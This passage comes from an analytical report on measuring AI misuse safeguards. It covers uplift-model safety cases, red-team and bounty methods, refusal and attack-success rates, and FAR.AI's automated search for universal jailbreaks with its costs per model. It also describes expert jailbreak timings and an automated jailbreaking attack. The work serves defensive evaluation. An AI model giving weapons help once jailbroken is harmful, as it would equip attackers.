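Clymer and colleagues, three of whom worked at the institute, answered with an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level, with evidence for each step. Their imaginary developer has a model that would give real help with some large-scale attack if it had no safeguards, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. It has to show that the safeguards keep expected harm, in deaths or financial damage per year, below a number fixed in advance. The method applies only to models that the developer runs itself, not to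 open-weight models.

### Measuring the effort

The developer first has specialists in the relevant weapon or attack write a set of harmful requests. The set covers every stage of the work, in about the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards never see the set, so they can't tune the safeguards to it. If some requests are too dangerous to give to testers, the developer can use milder substitutes, but then has to show that it trained the safeguards to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly.

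A red team then tries to get the requests answered. It includes contractors hired for their skill at jailbreaking and members of the public who earn a bounty for each success. The rules favour the testers, who can take the requests in any order, word them however they like, search the internet, consult other AI models and spend a cash budget on black-market jailbreaks. Contractors earn a bonus for doing well, and the developer drops those who lag far behind the others. None of them may own shares in the company, because a shareholder would profit if the model passed.

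The rules are lenient so that any error overstates the risk. If skilled, well-paid testers need 25 days, a novice probably needs at least as long.

A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve that relates time spent on evasion to the number of requests answered. The curve rises steadily if the tester has to struggle for every answer, but stays flat for a long time and then jumps if the tester finds a universal jailbreak. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the test period.

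The curves are hard to draw because many testers will run out of time before they succeed. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) deals with a similar problem in tests of AI agents by using survival analysis, the statistical methods medical researchers use to compare how long patients live. It estimates the chance that red-teaming has produced a first jailbreak by each point in a fixed budget. Clymer and colleagues need somewhat more than the chance of a first jailbreak, because their attacker wants a long series of answers.

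The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept getting banned would spend their time opening accounts and find few jailbreaks. In the main test, instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds a time penalty to their score. The penalty is based on how long a second team takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which experts then adjust for illegal methods the team can't try.

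### From hours to harm

Clymer and colleagues call the next part the uplift model. Its central formula is

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where t runs from zero to infinity and

- a is the number of attempts a year,
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt,
- t is the time an attacker puts into an attempt,
- p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker puts in time t, and
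- f(t) describes attackers' patience, as the probability density of the time they are willing to spend.

The integral gives the average chance of success across attackers. It multiplies the chance of success at each amount of time by the share of attackers who would put in that much time, then adds up the results.

The developer works out the risk in three situations, which differ only in the success curve p. One curve, p_none, describes a world without the AI assistant. Another, p_pre, describes an assistant with no safeguards. The third, p_post, describes the assistant as released, with its safeguards. The uplift is the risk under p_post minus the risk under p_none. (The paper's formula for the no-assistant case prints p_pre, apparently by mistake, since its own definitions call for p_none.)

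Experts estimate p_none directly. They estimate p_pre with the help of tests of what the unsafeguarded model can do. The red team's results then determine p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests the attacker has had answered, Q is the number answered per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total number of days spent evading safeguards to get those r answers. Without safeguards, an attacker gets r answers in r/Q days. With safeguards, the same answers take r/Q + E(r) days and give the attacker the same chance of success. Safeguards therefore shift the success curve to the right, and they reduce risk only because some attackers give up before their chance of success becomes significant.

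### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs 100 answers from an AI assistant and an attacker can use 5 a day. The work would take 20 days if the assistant had no safeguards, and 60 days without the assistant. Everyone who finishes has the same chance of success, and anyone who stops early has none.

Suppose also that patience follows an exponential distribution, so the same fraction of the remaining attackers gives up each day. The share still trying after t days is then e^(−t/m), where m is the average patience. Let m be 30 days for novices and 180 days for organised groups.

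| | Days needed | Novices who finish | Groups who finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 51.3% | 89.5% |
| Universal jailbreak, 7 hours once | 20.9 | 49.9% | 89.0% |
| 2 hours of evasion for every answer | 45 | 22.3% | 77.9% |
| No assistant | 60 | 13.5% | 71.7% |

A universal jailbreak that takes 7 hours to find adds less than one eight-hour working day to an attacker's work. It cuts the number of novices who finish by about 3% and the number of groups by about 0.5%. If the attacker instead needs 100 answers and each takes 2 hours to get, the total is 200 hours, or 25 working days, and the cuts are about 57% for novices and 13% for groups. This is why developers worry so much about universal jailbreaks, and why the time to the first jailbreak is a poor measure of risk unless we also know how many answers that jailbreak will unlock.

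To stop 90% of the attackers who would otherwise finish, a safeguard has to take 2.3 times their average patience to evade. That is 69 days of effort for these novices and 414 days for the groups.

Account bans can help even when the jailbreak takes little effort. If an attacker loses four accounts and needs three days to replace each, the bans add 12 days. That delay alone cuts the number of novices who finish by about a third and the number of groups who finish by about 6%.

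The percentages so far count everyone who finishes, including people who would have finished without the model. Subtracting the last row of the table gives the model's uplift. For groups, the uplift is 17.8 percentage points without safeguards and 6.2 when each answer takes 2 hours to get. The safeguard therefore removes about 65% of the uplift for groups, although it reduces the number that finish by only 13%. For novices, it removes 77% of the uplift. The universal jailbreak restores nearly all the uplift for both.

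The last row also shows a limit on what a safeguard can achieve. If evasion took more than 40 days, a sensible attacker would ignore the model and spend 60 days with books and search engines. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers keep making the same requests however long evasion takes. If evasion took long enough, their formula would leave people with access to the model worse off than people without it, so anyone using the formula should set any negative uplift to zero.

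### When a safeguard suddenly fails

A red team's average can quickly become outdated. Suppose one tester in ten finds the 7-hour universal jailbreak and the other nine need 2 hours per answer. If attackers resemble the testers, the safeguards reduce the number of novices who finish by about 51%. Once someone posts that jailbreak online, the reduction is at most 3%.

The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release. Its red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, and the developer buys them on the black market when the price falls to something a novice might pay. If risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

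Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation to check whether a month is fast enough. Attackers start at random times during the year and progress along the p_post curve. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working completely. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the faster pace of p_pre. The program adds up the risk for each day and averages it over many runs.

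Before the jailbreak, the risk rises for some months after release and then levels off. After the jailbreak, it climbs to a higher plateau. In the published run, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a developer that reacted within one month would have kept it below the threshold.

There is a delay because making a weapon takes attackers weeks or months of work beyond getting answers, and the developer can use that time. But the three-month figure depends on the model's settings, and other settings give much less time. In the worked example, an attacker who needs 2 hours of evasion per answer gets one answer every 0.45 days. If a free universal jailbreak appeared, the interval would drop to 0.2 days. Attackers already under way would get answers 2.25 times as fast, and the number finishing each day would more than double immediately. A novice who started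 on the day of the leak could finish in 20 days.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and agree that it would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause great harm within days. Cutting off access also leaves an attacker with any answers already saved. The authors assume that attackers use a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from asking for more, but the repair would hardly affect someone who had collected a month's worth in one evening.

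### How far to trust the numbers

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false but that all "can be made conservative", meaning that any error would overstate the risk. That is harder than it sounds for the assumption that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attacker needs.

Like the simpler sum given earlier, the formula holds the number of attempts fixed, and it also fixes damage and patience. This can cause a large error. Suppose 100 novices a year would try without the assistant and 300 would try with it. On the figures in the table, about 13.5 would finish without it and 67 with the safeguarded version, so the uplift is about 53 people a year. If the developer tries to be cautious by setting attempts at 300 throughout, the formula gives only about 26, because it subtracts the expected successes of 200 people who would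 not have tried without the assistant. It would be more cautious to compare the whole risk with the threshold and subtract nothing.

Fixing the number of attempts could also make the uplift model understate the benefit of safeguards, since identity checks and the chance of a report to the police may deter some people from trying at all.

Murray and colleagues model cyberattacks using the probability of success instead of time. They estimate how much AI raises an attacker's chance of getting through each step of an attack, and define "efficacy uplift" as the probability that the whole attack succeeds with AI divided by the probability without it. They estimated that current AI raised this ratio above 1 for seven of their nine kinds of attack. The exceptions were a data breach by attackers in the second of RAND's five tiers and espionage by those in the highest. The ratio doesn't show the absolute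 increase in probability, and a doubling from one in a million to two in a million matters much less than a doubling from 20% to 40%.

The expert estimates are the weakest part of Clymer and colleagues' method. Nobody can survey would-be mass murderers about how long they would keep trying, but the results depend heavily on that number. If novices would persist for 90 days on average rather than 30, the 2-hours-per-answer safeguard would cut the number who finish by 24% instead of 57%. If the estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success could each be wrong by a factor of three, the estimated risk could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

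Better data could narrow some of these gaps. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety evaluations rely too much on fixed benchmarks and red-teaming, and should measure uplift. Uplift trials could supply p_none and p_pre. Data on the safeguards themselves may come more slowly. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says the rapid pace of development makes it difficult to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them. Timm and colleagues, who measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, settled for a minimum standard because a full safety case would need deep risk modelling.

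The paper describes its model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argues that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Choosing pessimistic values for every parameter would protect the public, but the paper warns that it could also lead to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no reason.

Their reply is more convincing for comparing safeguards than for showing that risk is below a fixed threshold. When a developer compares two safeguards against the same type of attacker, the number of attempts and the damage cancel out, which removes much of the guesswork. The developer can then use the model to show that making every answer take more effort to get reduces risk more than adding a few hours to the search for a universal jailbreak. To show that risk is below a threshold, the developer needs every number, and in the example safety case the evidence for many of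 them is just "expert assessment". That is also the evidence given that the requests are representative and that the six assumptions and the simulation err on the safe side.

Other industries have long experience with arguments of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral centre for safe AI, argues that safety cases for advanced AI should adopt the theory and methods of safety assurance, the discipline behind safety cases in other safety-critical fields. The paper is mainly about models that might deceive their developers, but its case study also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

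### Attacks that need few answers

The model works best when an attacker has to return to the assistant repeatedly. If an attacker needs only three answers and evasion takes 2 hours for each, the safeguards add 6 hours and the number of novices who finish falls by only 2.5%. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is difficult to justify for attacks that need only a few answers, and they leave fast attacks as an open question. Hacking may often need few answers, since the attacker may want only one working piece of malicious code.

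Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, that they would make to a model with no safeguards. A sensible attacker would evade the safeguards only for the hardest questions and look up the rest. If 20 of the 100 answers were hard to find elsewhere and the others were easy to find, evasion would take 40 hours instead of 200, and the safeguards would reduce the number of novices who finish by about 15% instead of 57%.

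### Attackers who are not novices

The safety case covers only novices, whom the authors also call "lone wolves". It relies on experts to support its claim that the model can't raise risk above the threshold in any other way. If a model could also help trained people, the developer would need another argument, with different numbers for each type of attacker.

Casual users drop out almost by definition, because an attempt counts only after more than two weeks of work.

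Skilled specialists need fewer answers. A trained microbiologist stuck at one point might need five, which at 2 hours each is little more than a day's work. Specialists are also much more likely to succeed without the model, and the uplift will vary so much among them that an average could mislead.

Organised groups are more patient than lone attackers and can divide the work. The 200 hours that delay a lone attacker by 25 working days would delay a group by 5 days if five members shared them. If groups have an average patience of 180 days, this shorter delay would reduce the number that finish by under 3%, compared with 13% for the full 25 days. All members could also use a universal jailbreak that one of them found, so a red team of people working alone could badly overestimate the effort a group needs to evade safeguards.

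State-backed teams can spend years on a project, so 25 days is trivial for them. They could also employ full-time staff to attack the safeguards, which no bounty programme reproduces. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company may one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its current tests can simulate. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to develop internal red-teaming, probably with a lot of automation, that does better than the hundreds of people in its bounty programme combined. It hopes that this could eventually keep it ahead of state-sponsored teams.

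For attackers like these, making evasion slower is probably less useful than measures outside the AI model, which the formula can also account for. Stronger defences in hospitals or power grids would lower the damage from a successful attack or the chance that an attack succeeds, with or without AI.

### Anthropic's argument in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes a similar argument about chemical and biological weapons but does not use an uplift model. It concludes that the company's models add a "very low but not negligible" amount to catastrophic risk. The report assumes, as Anthropic did in May 2025, that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrates on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact.

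The company had expected that such jailbreaks would be publicly known on at most one day in every five to ten. In the worked example, an attacker needs 100 answers. One who can get only 5 a day needs 20 days on which a jailbreak works, which would take 100 to 200 days. If attackers lose patience as fast while waiting as while working, the number of novices who finish falls by 93% to more than 99%, and the number of groups by 36% to 63%. But if an attacker can collect all 100 answers on the first day a jailbreak works, a ten-day wait cuts the number of novices who finish by only 28%.

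A lot therefore depends on whether one long session is enough. Anthropic says it can't be confident about this. It thinks attackers with months to spend are far more likely to benefit from continuing help than from one session. If that is wrong, it thinks its safeguards would still reduce risk, but it has less confidence in them.

In February, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since it introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025, a better result than it had predicted. But it took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported privately. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, more than the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice attacker. Someone selling a jailbreak would usually get more from Anthropic than from a lone attacker, but a well-funded group could outbid the company.

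Limited tests also reassured Anthropic, because most jailbreaks made the model less capable, sometimes much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that jailbreaks will keep having this effect. Clymer and colleagues' simulation already uses the more pessimistic assumption that a model whose safeguards have failed is as useful to an attacker as one that never had any.

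Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report formally models the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, but treats the risk from chemical and biological weapons less formally.

The August report also bears on the claim in Clymer and colleagues' safety case that the safeguards will stay in place. They support this claim with the developer's commitments and the observation that no outsider seems likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that no outsider caused. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around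 133 million exchanges. For those people, the classifiers added nothing to E(r), however long they would have delayed a tester using the public product.

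## What adversarial tests measure, and for which attackers

The effort needed to get past a safeguard is the easiest part of Clymer and colleagues' formula to measure, but most published tests measure something simpler. The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is more informative, and the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak is more informative still.

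### Refusal rates

Testers measure a refusal rate by sending a model a fixed list of undisguised harmful requests and counting how many it declines. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so testers often add harmless requests on the same subjects. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers into an index that gives more weight to the refusals. For now the index covers only harmful requests with no legitimate use, which excludes the harder cases where a security tester and a criminal would type the same words.

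Refusal rates can also change over time, so a figure that a company publishes at launch may be wrong a few months later. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio regularly reruns a set of 542 biology prompts on many companies' models, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently on different days. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models' scores hardly changed in the month to 5 November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

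A perfect score for a full system can hide a weak layer of safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests run with and without the classifiers around the model, before OpenAI released it in November 2026. With all safeguards on, the system refused every request in one set that sought help in evading screening. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, so anyone who got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request on that test. Testing only the full system would have given the same perfect score before and after the fix.

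Tests that use plain requests imitate a casual user, who leaves when the model refuses. They are a poor guide to how a model holds up against anyone more determined. The best evidence for this comes from the AI Security Leaderboard, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Timm and colleagues, who ran its tests, sent four leading models 360 harmful requests with no jailbreak. They repeated each request ten times and counted it as answered if any reply gave real help. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each (a 99.7% refusal rate), and Grok 4.5 answered fifteen (95.8%). But when the testers added jailbreaks, they found hundreds of universal ones for Gemini and Grok and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

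### Attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that get a harmful answer. It depends so heavily on the attacks, the requests and the grading that figures from different tests are hardly comparable. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the networking company Cisco got information on biological weapons out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with biological weapons at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Those two models are newer than any that Cisco could have tested in July 2026, and may be better protected. The 88% was also Cisco's highest result, and the two organisations used different attacks.

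A low success rate per attempt isn't reassuring in itself, because attackers can easily try many times. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, because some people are much better at jailbreaking than others. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. Participants averaged more than 1,200 messages each, but 74% never succeeded. The other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each. Many of those who failed probably sent a few messages and left, so persistence explains part of the difference. Even so, 2.8% is too high an estimate for most people who would try a jailbreak once or twice and too low for the few who are good at it.

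Test results also depend on how answers are graded. Researchers used to count a jailbreak as a success if the answer began by agreeing to help. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, explains that this no longer works because OpenAI now trains its models to give a safe partial answer where they might once have refused. A person who asks how to build explosives may get a safety lecture and a list of licensed pyrotechnicians, which a careless grader would record as a successful attack.

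### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Someone building a weapon needs many answers, so FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks and measured what it took to find them. It tested the four companies' flagship models in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. It used 360 requests, 72 each on chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whoever asked, and outside specialists reviewed those. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

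The team built its attacks from 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of which it adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Testing all 1,500 variants on every request and all four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so the team used a three-stage filter, applied separately to each model and field:

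1. Try the variant on 8 requests, and keep it if at least 4 succeed.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and keep it if at least 12 succeed.
3. Try it on all 72 requests in the field, and call it universal if at least 54 succeed, which is 75%.

| Model | Requests answered without a jailbreak (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
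|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |

The previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks. But newer models are not always safer. In biology, ten of the expert's variants were universal against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, however, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

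FAR.AI used three automated graders, which checked whether an answer gave usable help, whether it addressed the request, and how many items it contained from a checklist of harmful details. An attempt counted as a success only if it satisfied all three. On a sample of 600 answers, the graders agreed with human judges 89% of the time. They passed 2.3% of the answers that humans judged to be failures and rejected 23.6% of those that humans judged to be successes.

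Those misses make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If the graders missed successes at the same rate everywhere, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, they missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score 67% on average and pass the final stage only about one time in twelve. This may be one reason random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models. The true effect is probably smaller, since the graders are more likely to miss borderline answers than thorough ones.

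Other signs also suggest that biology is better protected. Without any jailbreak, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked between 81% and 100% of the biological requests before the model could answer, but Gemini blocked almost none of the requests in other fields. According to Cognitive Revolution, Gleave's explanation is that companies started with biology, where the line between dangerous and harmless questions is clearer. A company that can protect one field this well could presumably do more for the others.

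FAR.AI compiled the checklists from answers it got by jailbreaking DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. A response could therefore count as a success without containing anything that freely downloadable model hadn't already provided. The leaderboard measures whether safeguards hold, not uplift.

### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on queries during the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's launch announcement, says $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". That seems inconsistent with the technical results, in which each jailbreak behind the $58 figure was universal in at least one field but none was universal in biology.

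A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to be sure it is reliable. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests each variant cheaply, checks the promising ones on about a hundred requests, and stops at the first that passes. Outside biology, the estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. An attacker who skipped the cheap test would spend several times as much, up to $6,200 for hacking with Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every assumption the team tried.

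All of these sums are well below the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a determined novice. But they cover only the price of queries, and they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. A novice would have to build something similar or work by hand. FAR.AI says a person could find some of the building blocks online in about fifteen minutes, but Gleave adds that almost none work alone. The figures are therefore better for ranking models than for predicting what an attacker would actually spend.

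FAR.AI also published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. It requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the tested kinds can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Every defence it calls for is already in use at other leading companies. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of the standard in July. Meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, because it leaves out whole classes of attack.

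### How much skill adds

The expert's results are the most direct evidence on attacker skill. With half as many variants, the expert found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, up from 63, and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from 18. The share of variants that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. To find a universal jailbreak for Gemini, someone picking at random would need to try 56 variants on average, while the expert would need to try about two.

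The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more fields. But they mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random variants, since both worked most often on the same models and in the same fields.

One expert made these choices, so another might gain more or less. FAR.AI also required the 500 variants to cover 23 basic approaches about equally, and the expert did not tailor them to any particular model, whereas a real attacker would concentrate on whatever worked.

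Because this was skill with AI models and not with weapons, the result applies most clearly to an organised group that hires a jailbreaker.

The requests that openly stated a harmful purpose help show how well safeguards work against novices. Without a jailbreak, none of the four models answered any of them. Cognitive Revolution reports that with jailbreaks, these requests were barely harder to get through than the technical ones. Refusal training seems to make models good at recognising people who state a harmful purpose, but a jailbreak removes most of that advantage.

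Against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert's skill achieved nothing, since none of the 500 variants was universal in any field.

### What finding nothing proves

A search that finds nothing can still put a limit on how common jailbreaks are. Suppose a share p of all variants are universal jailbreaks. The chance of testing n variants at random and finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

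p ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 variants drawn at random from a pool all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the pool would work, a result statisticians call the rule of three. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then have to test at least 333 variants on average to find one that works.

Timm and colleagues use this rule to estimate the cost of breaking the two models they couldn't break. Their formula divides by the number of successful variants, adjusted for each one's reliability. With no successes the cost would be infinite, so they replace the zero with 3, which gives a lower bound of about $14,200. If a universal jailbreak exists among the variants, they are 95% confident that finding it would cost at least that much.

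This is a bound on the average cost, however, and some attackers would spend much less. If exactly 0.3% of variants worked, about 9% of attackers would find one within their first 33 attempts, at roughly a tenth of the average cost.

The bound also depends on how many variants the testers tried. If they had tried 10,000 and found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times higher with the same safeguards. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 bound in biology as Fable 5 because the search found nothing for them either. That doesn't mean the three models' biological safeguards are equally strong.

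This inference covers only attacks from the pool, which is its largest gap. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. The failure of 1,500 variants therefore does not show that a persistent attacker, whether a person or a program, would also fail.

### Hours of expert effort

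Tests with skilled people come closer to that kind of attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute times how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of its testing team, gave these figures:

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
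| Fields of misuse, same model | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government describes the increase in jailbreaking time from minutes to several hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The ten-minute figure comes from a public attack the team already knew, so it reflects the time needed to apply a jailbreak more than the time needed to discover one. Still, within six months that attack was no longer enough. Davies credits the companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

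A 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak can have little effect on risk if the original time was ten minutes. In the previous section's worked example, raising that time to 7 hours reduced the number of novices who finished by only about 3%.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems up to October 2025, and the institute found vulnerabilities in every one. Its published times for breaking safeguards also end in October 2025. In a more recent interview, Gleave said that a determined expert would need weeks to break the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models. If that means 15 full working days, the number of novices who finish in the worked example would fall by 39%, and the number of organised groups by 8%. An interview estimate is weaker evidence than a timed test, but it suggests that safeguards that were once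 trivial for experts to break are now an inconvenience to them, and may be a serious obstacle for people working alone.

Anthropic's classifiers have the longest public record of this kind of testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points but needed about 24% more computing.

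In February 2025 Anthropic put a demonstration system online and invited the public to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. After about 3,700 hours of collective effort, four people had got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The earlier result may have been right for the prototype, which differed from the demonstration system, but it was a poor guide to what would happen when new people attacked a new version.

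*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the successor, a two-stage system that judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

The rule of three also applies to hours of testing if we assume that testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate. Since they found none in 1,700 hours, we can be 95% confident that similar testers would need at least 567 hours on average to find one. That is 71 working days for one person, just over the 69 that would stop 90% of the novices in the worked example. A group of five could do the same work in about 14 days.

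Automation may change those figures. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including Constitutional Classifiers. The attack needs many attempts, which trigger many flags. A developer that monitors accounts over time therefore has a good chance of noticing it, while one that examines each conversation separately may not stop it. The difficulty of evasion then depends less on the attacker's skill than on how many accounts they can lose and still continue.

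### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A jailbroken model may give a detailed answer that is wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues called this loss of quality *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Weapons advice is dangerous to produce and difficult to grade, so they used harmless subjects with checkable answers. For example, they made models refuse to do mathematics, then jailbroke them and graded their answers. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

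In 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that the tax shrinks as models become more capable, and has almost vanished in the newest ones. This is compatible with the 92% figure, which was the worst case and came from an earlier generation of models. The newer result is the better guide to current models. Gleave concludes that developers shouldn't count on the tax for safety, as do Timm and colleagues.

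The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, matters most for novices, who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Suppose a hypothetical project has 20 steps and each needs a correct answer. If the model is right 95% of the time, a novice who trusts every answer has a 36% chance of completing all 20 steps. If a jailbreak lowers accuracy to 80%, that chance falls to about 1%. A specialist who spots most of the errors and asks again loses only some time. So if the tax has disappeared, novices have gained the most.

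FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct. So some of the 385 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 may have produced detailed but incorrect answers, though Zhu and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that most did.

### Where testers and attackers differ

Some differences between tests and real attacks make the tests too pessimistic about safeguards. Testers have permission, and nobody will report them to the police. Each failed attempt by a real attacker leaves a record with the company. FAR.AI's prices exclude lost accounts and the risk of arrest, which might deter many casual users and some novices.

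Account bans are less of an obstacle to people who know where to buy new accounts. Anthropic bars people in China from opening accounts, but Cognitive Revolution quotes Gleave as saying "everyone I know in China has a Claude account", because resellers supply them. He would require a minimum deposit for each account, which would make replacing banned accounts expensive without checking anyone's identity. Attackers could still avoid that expense by using stolen accounts, since the victims have already paid the deposit.

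Testers also have to finish before a product launch, a deadline that terrorists and intelligence services don't have. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, reported its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. Total hours can also mislead, because a hundred people who each try for 17 hours will mostly repeat the same early ideas, whereas one person who works for 1,700 hours can build on what failed.

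Prizes affect who takes part and what they look for. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million across 19 contests and 8.5 million conversations, or about 12 cents per conversation. That is enough to attract enthusiasts, but someone with a reliable jailbreak for a leading model might earn more by selling it privately. Contestants also have a reason to keep their methods secret until they are paid, while members of a criminal forum or a terrorist group may share everything.

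Tests that count only universal jailbreaks also don't cover attackers who need just a few answers. A jailbreak that succeeds on 30% of requests would fail FAR.AI's first stage most of the time. Gleave thinks narrow jailbreaks may be underrated.

Companies also disagree about which findings matter. Gleave says FAR.AI reported serious universal jailbreaks to one developer, which replied that they weren't on its roadmap, while another developer treated the same kind of result as an emergency. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a shared severity scale proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and similar to those security researchers use for software flaws. Like Anthropic's draft scale, it covers capability gained and ease of use, along with how widely a jailbreak works.

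None of these tests comes close to imitating a state-backed team. If finding a universal jailbreak took about 567 hours of work, the lower bound from Anthropic's test, twenty full-time staff would find one in about four working days.

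## Human trials of what AI adds for novices and experts

Adversarial tests measure how hard it is to get help from a model, but not whether that help makes anyone more dangerous. Researchers can test this by giving people a task and comparing those who have an AI model with those who have only the internet. If researchers assign the model at random, a gap between the groups too large to be due to chance is uplift.

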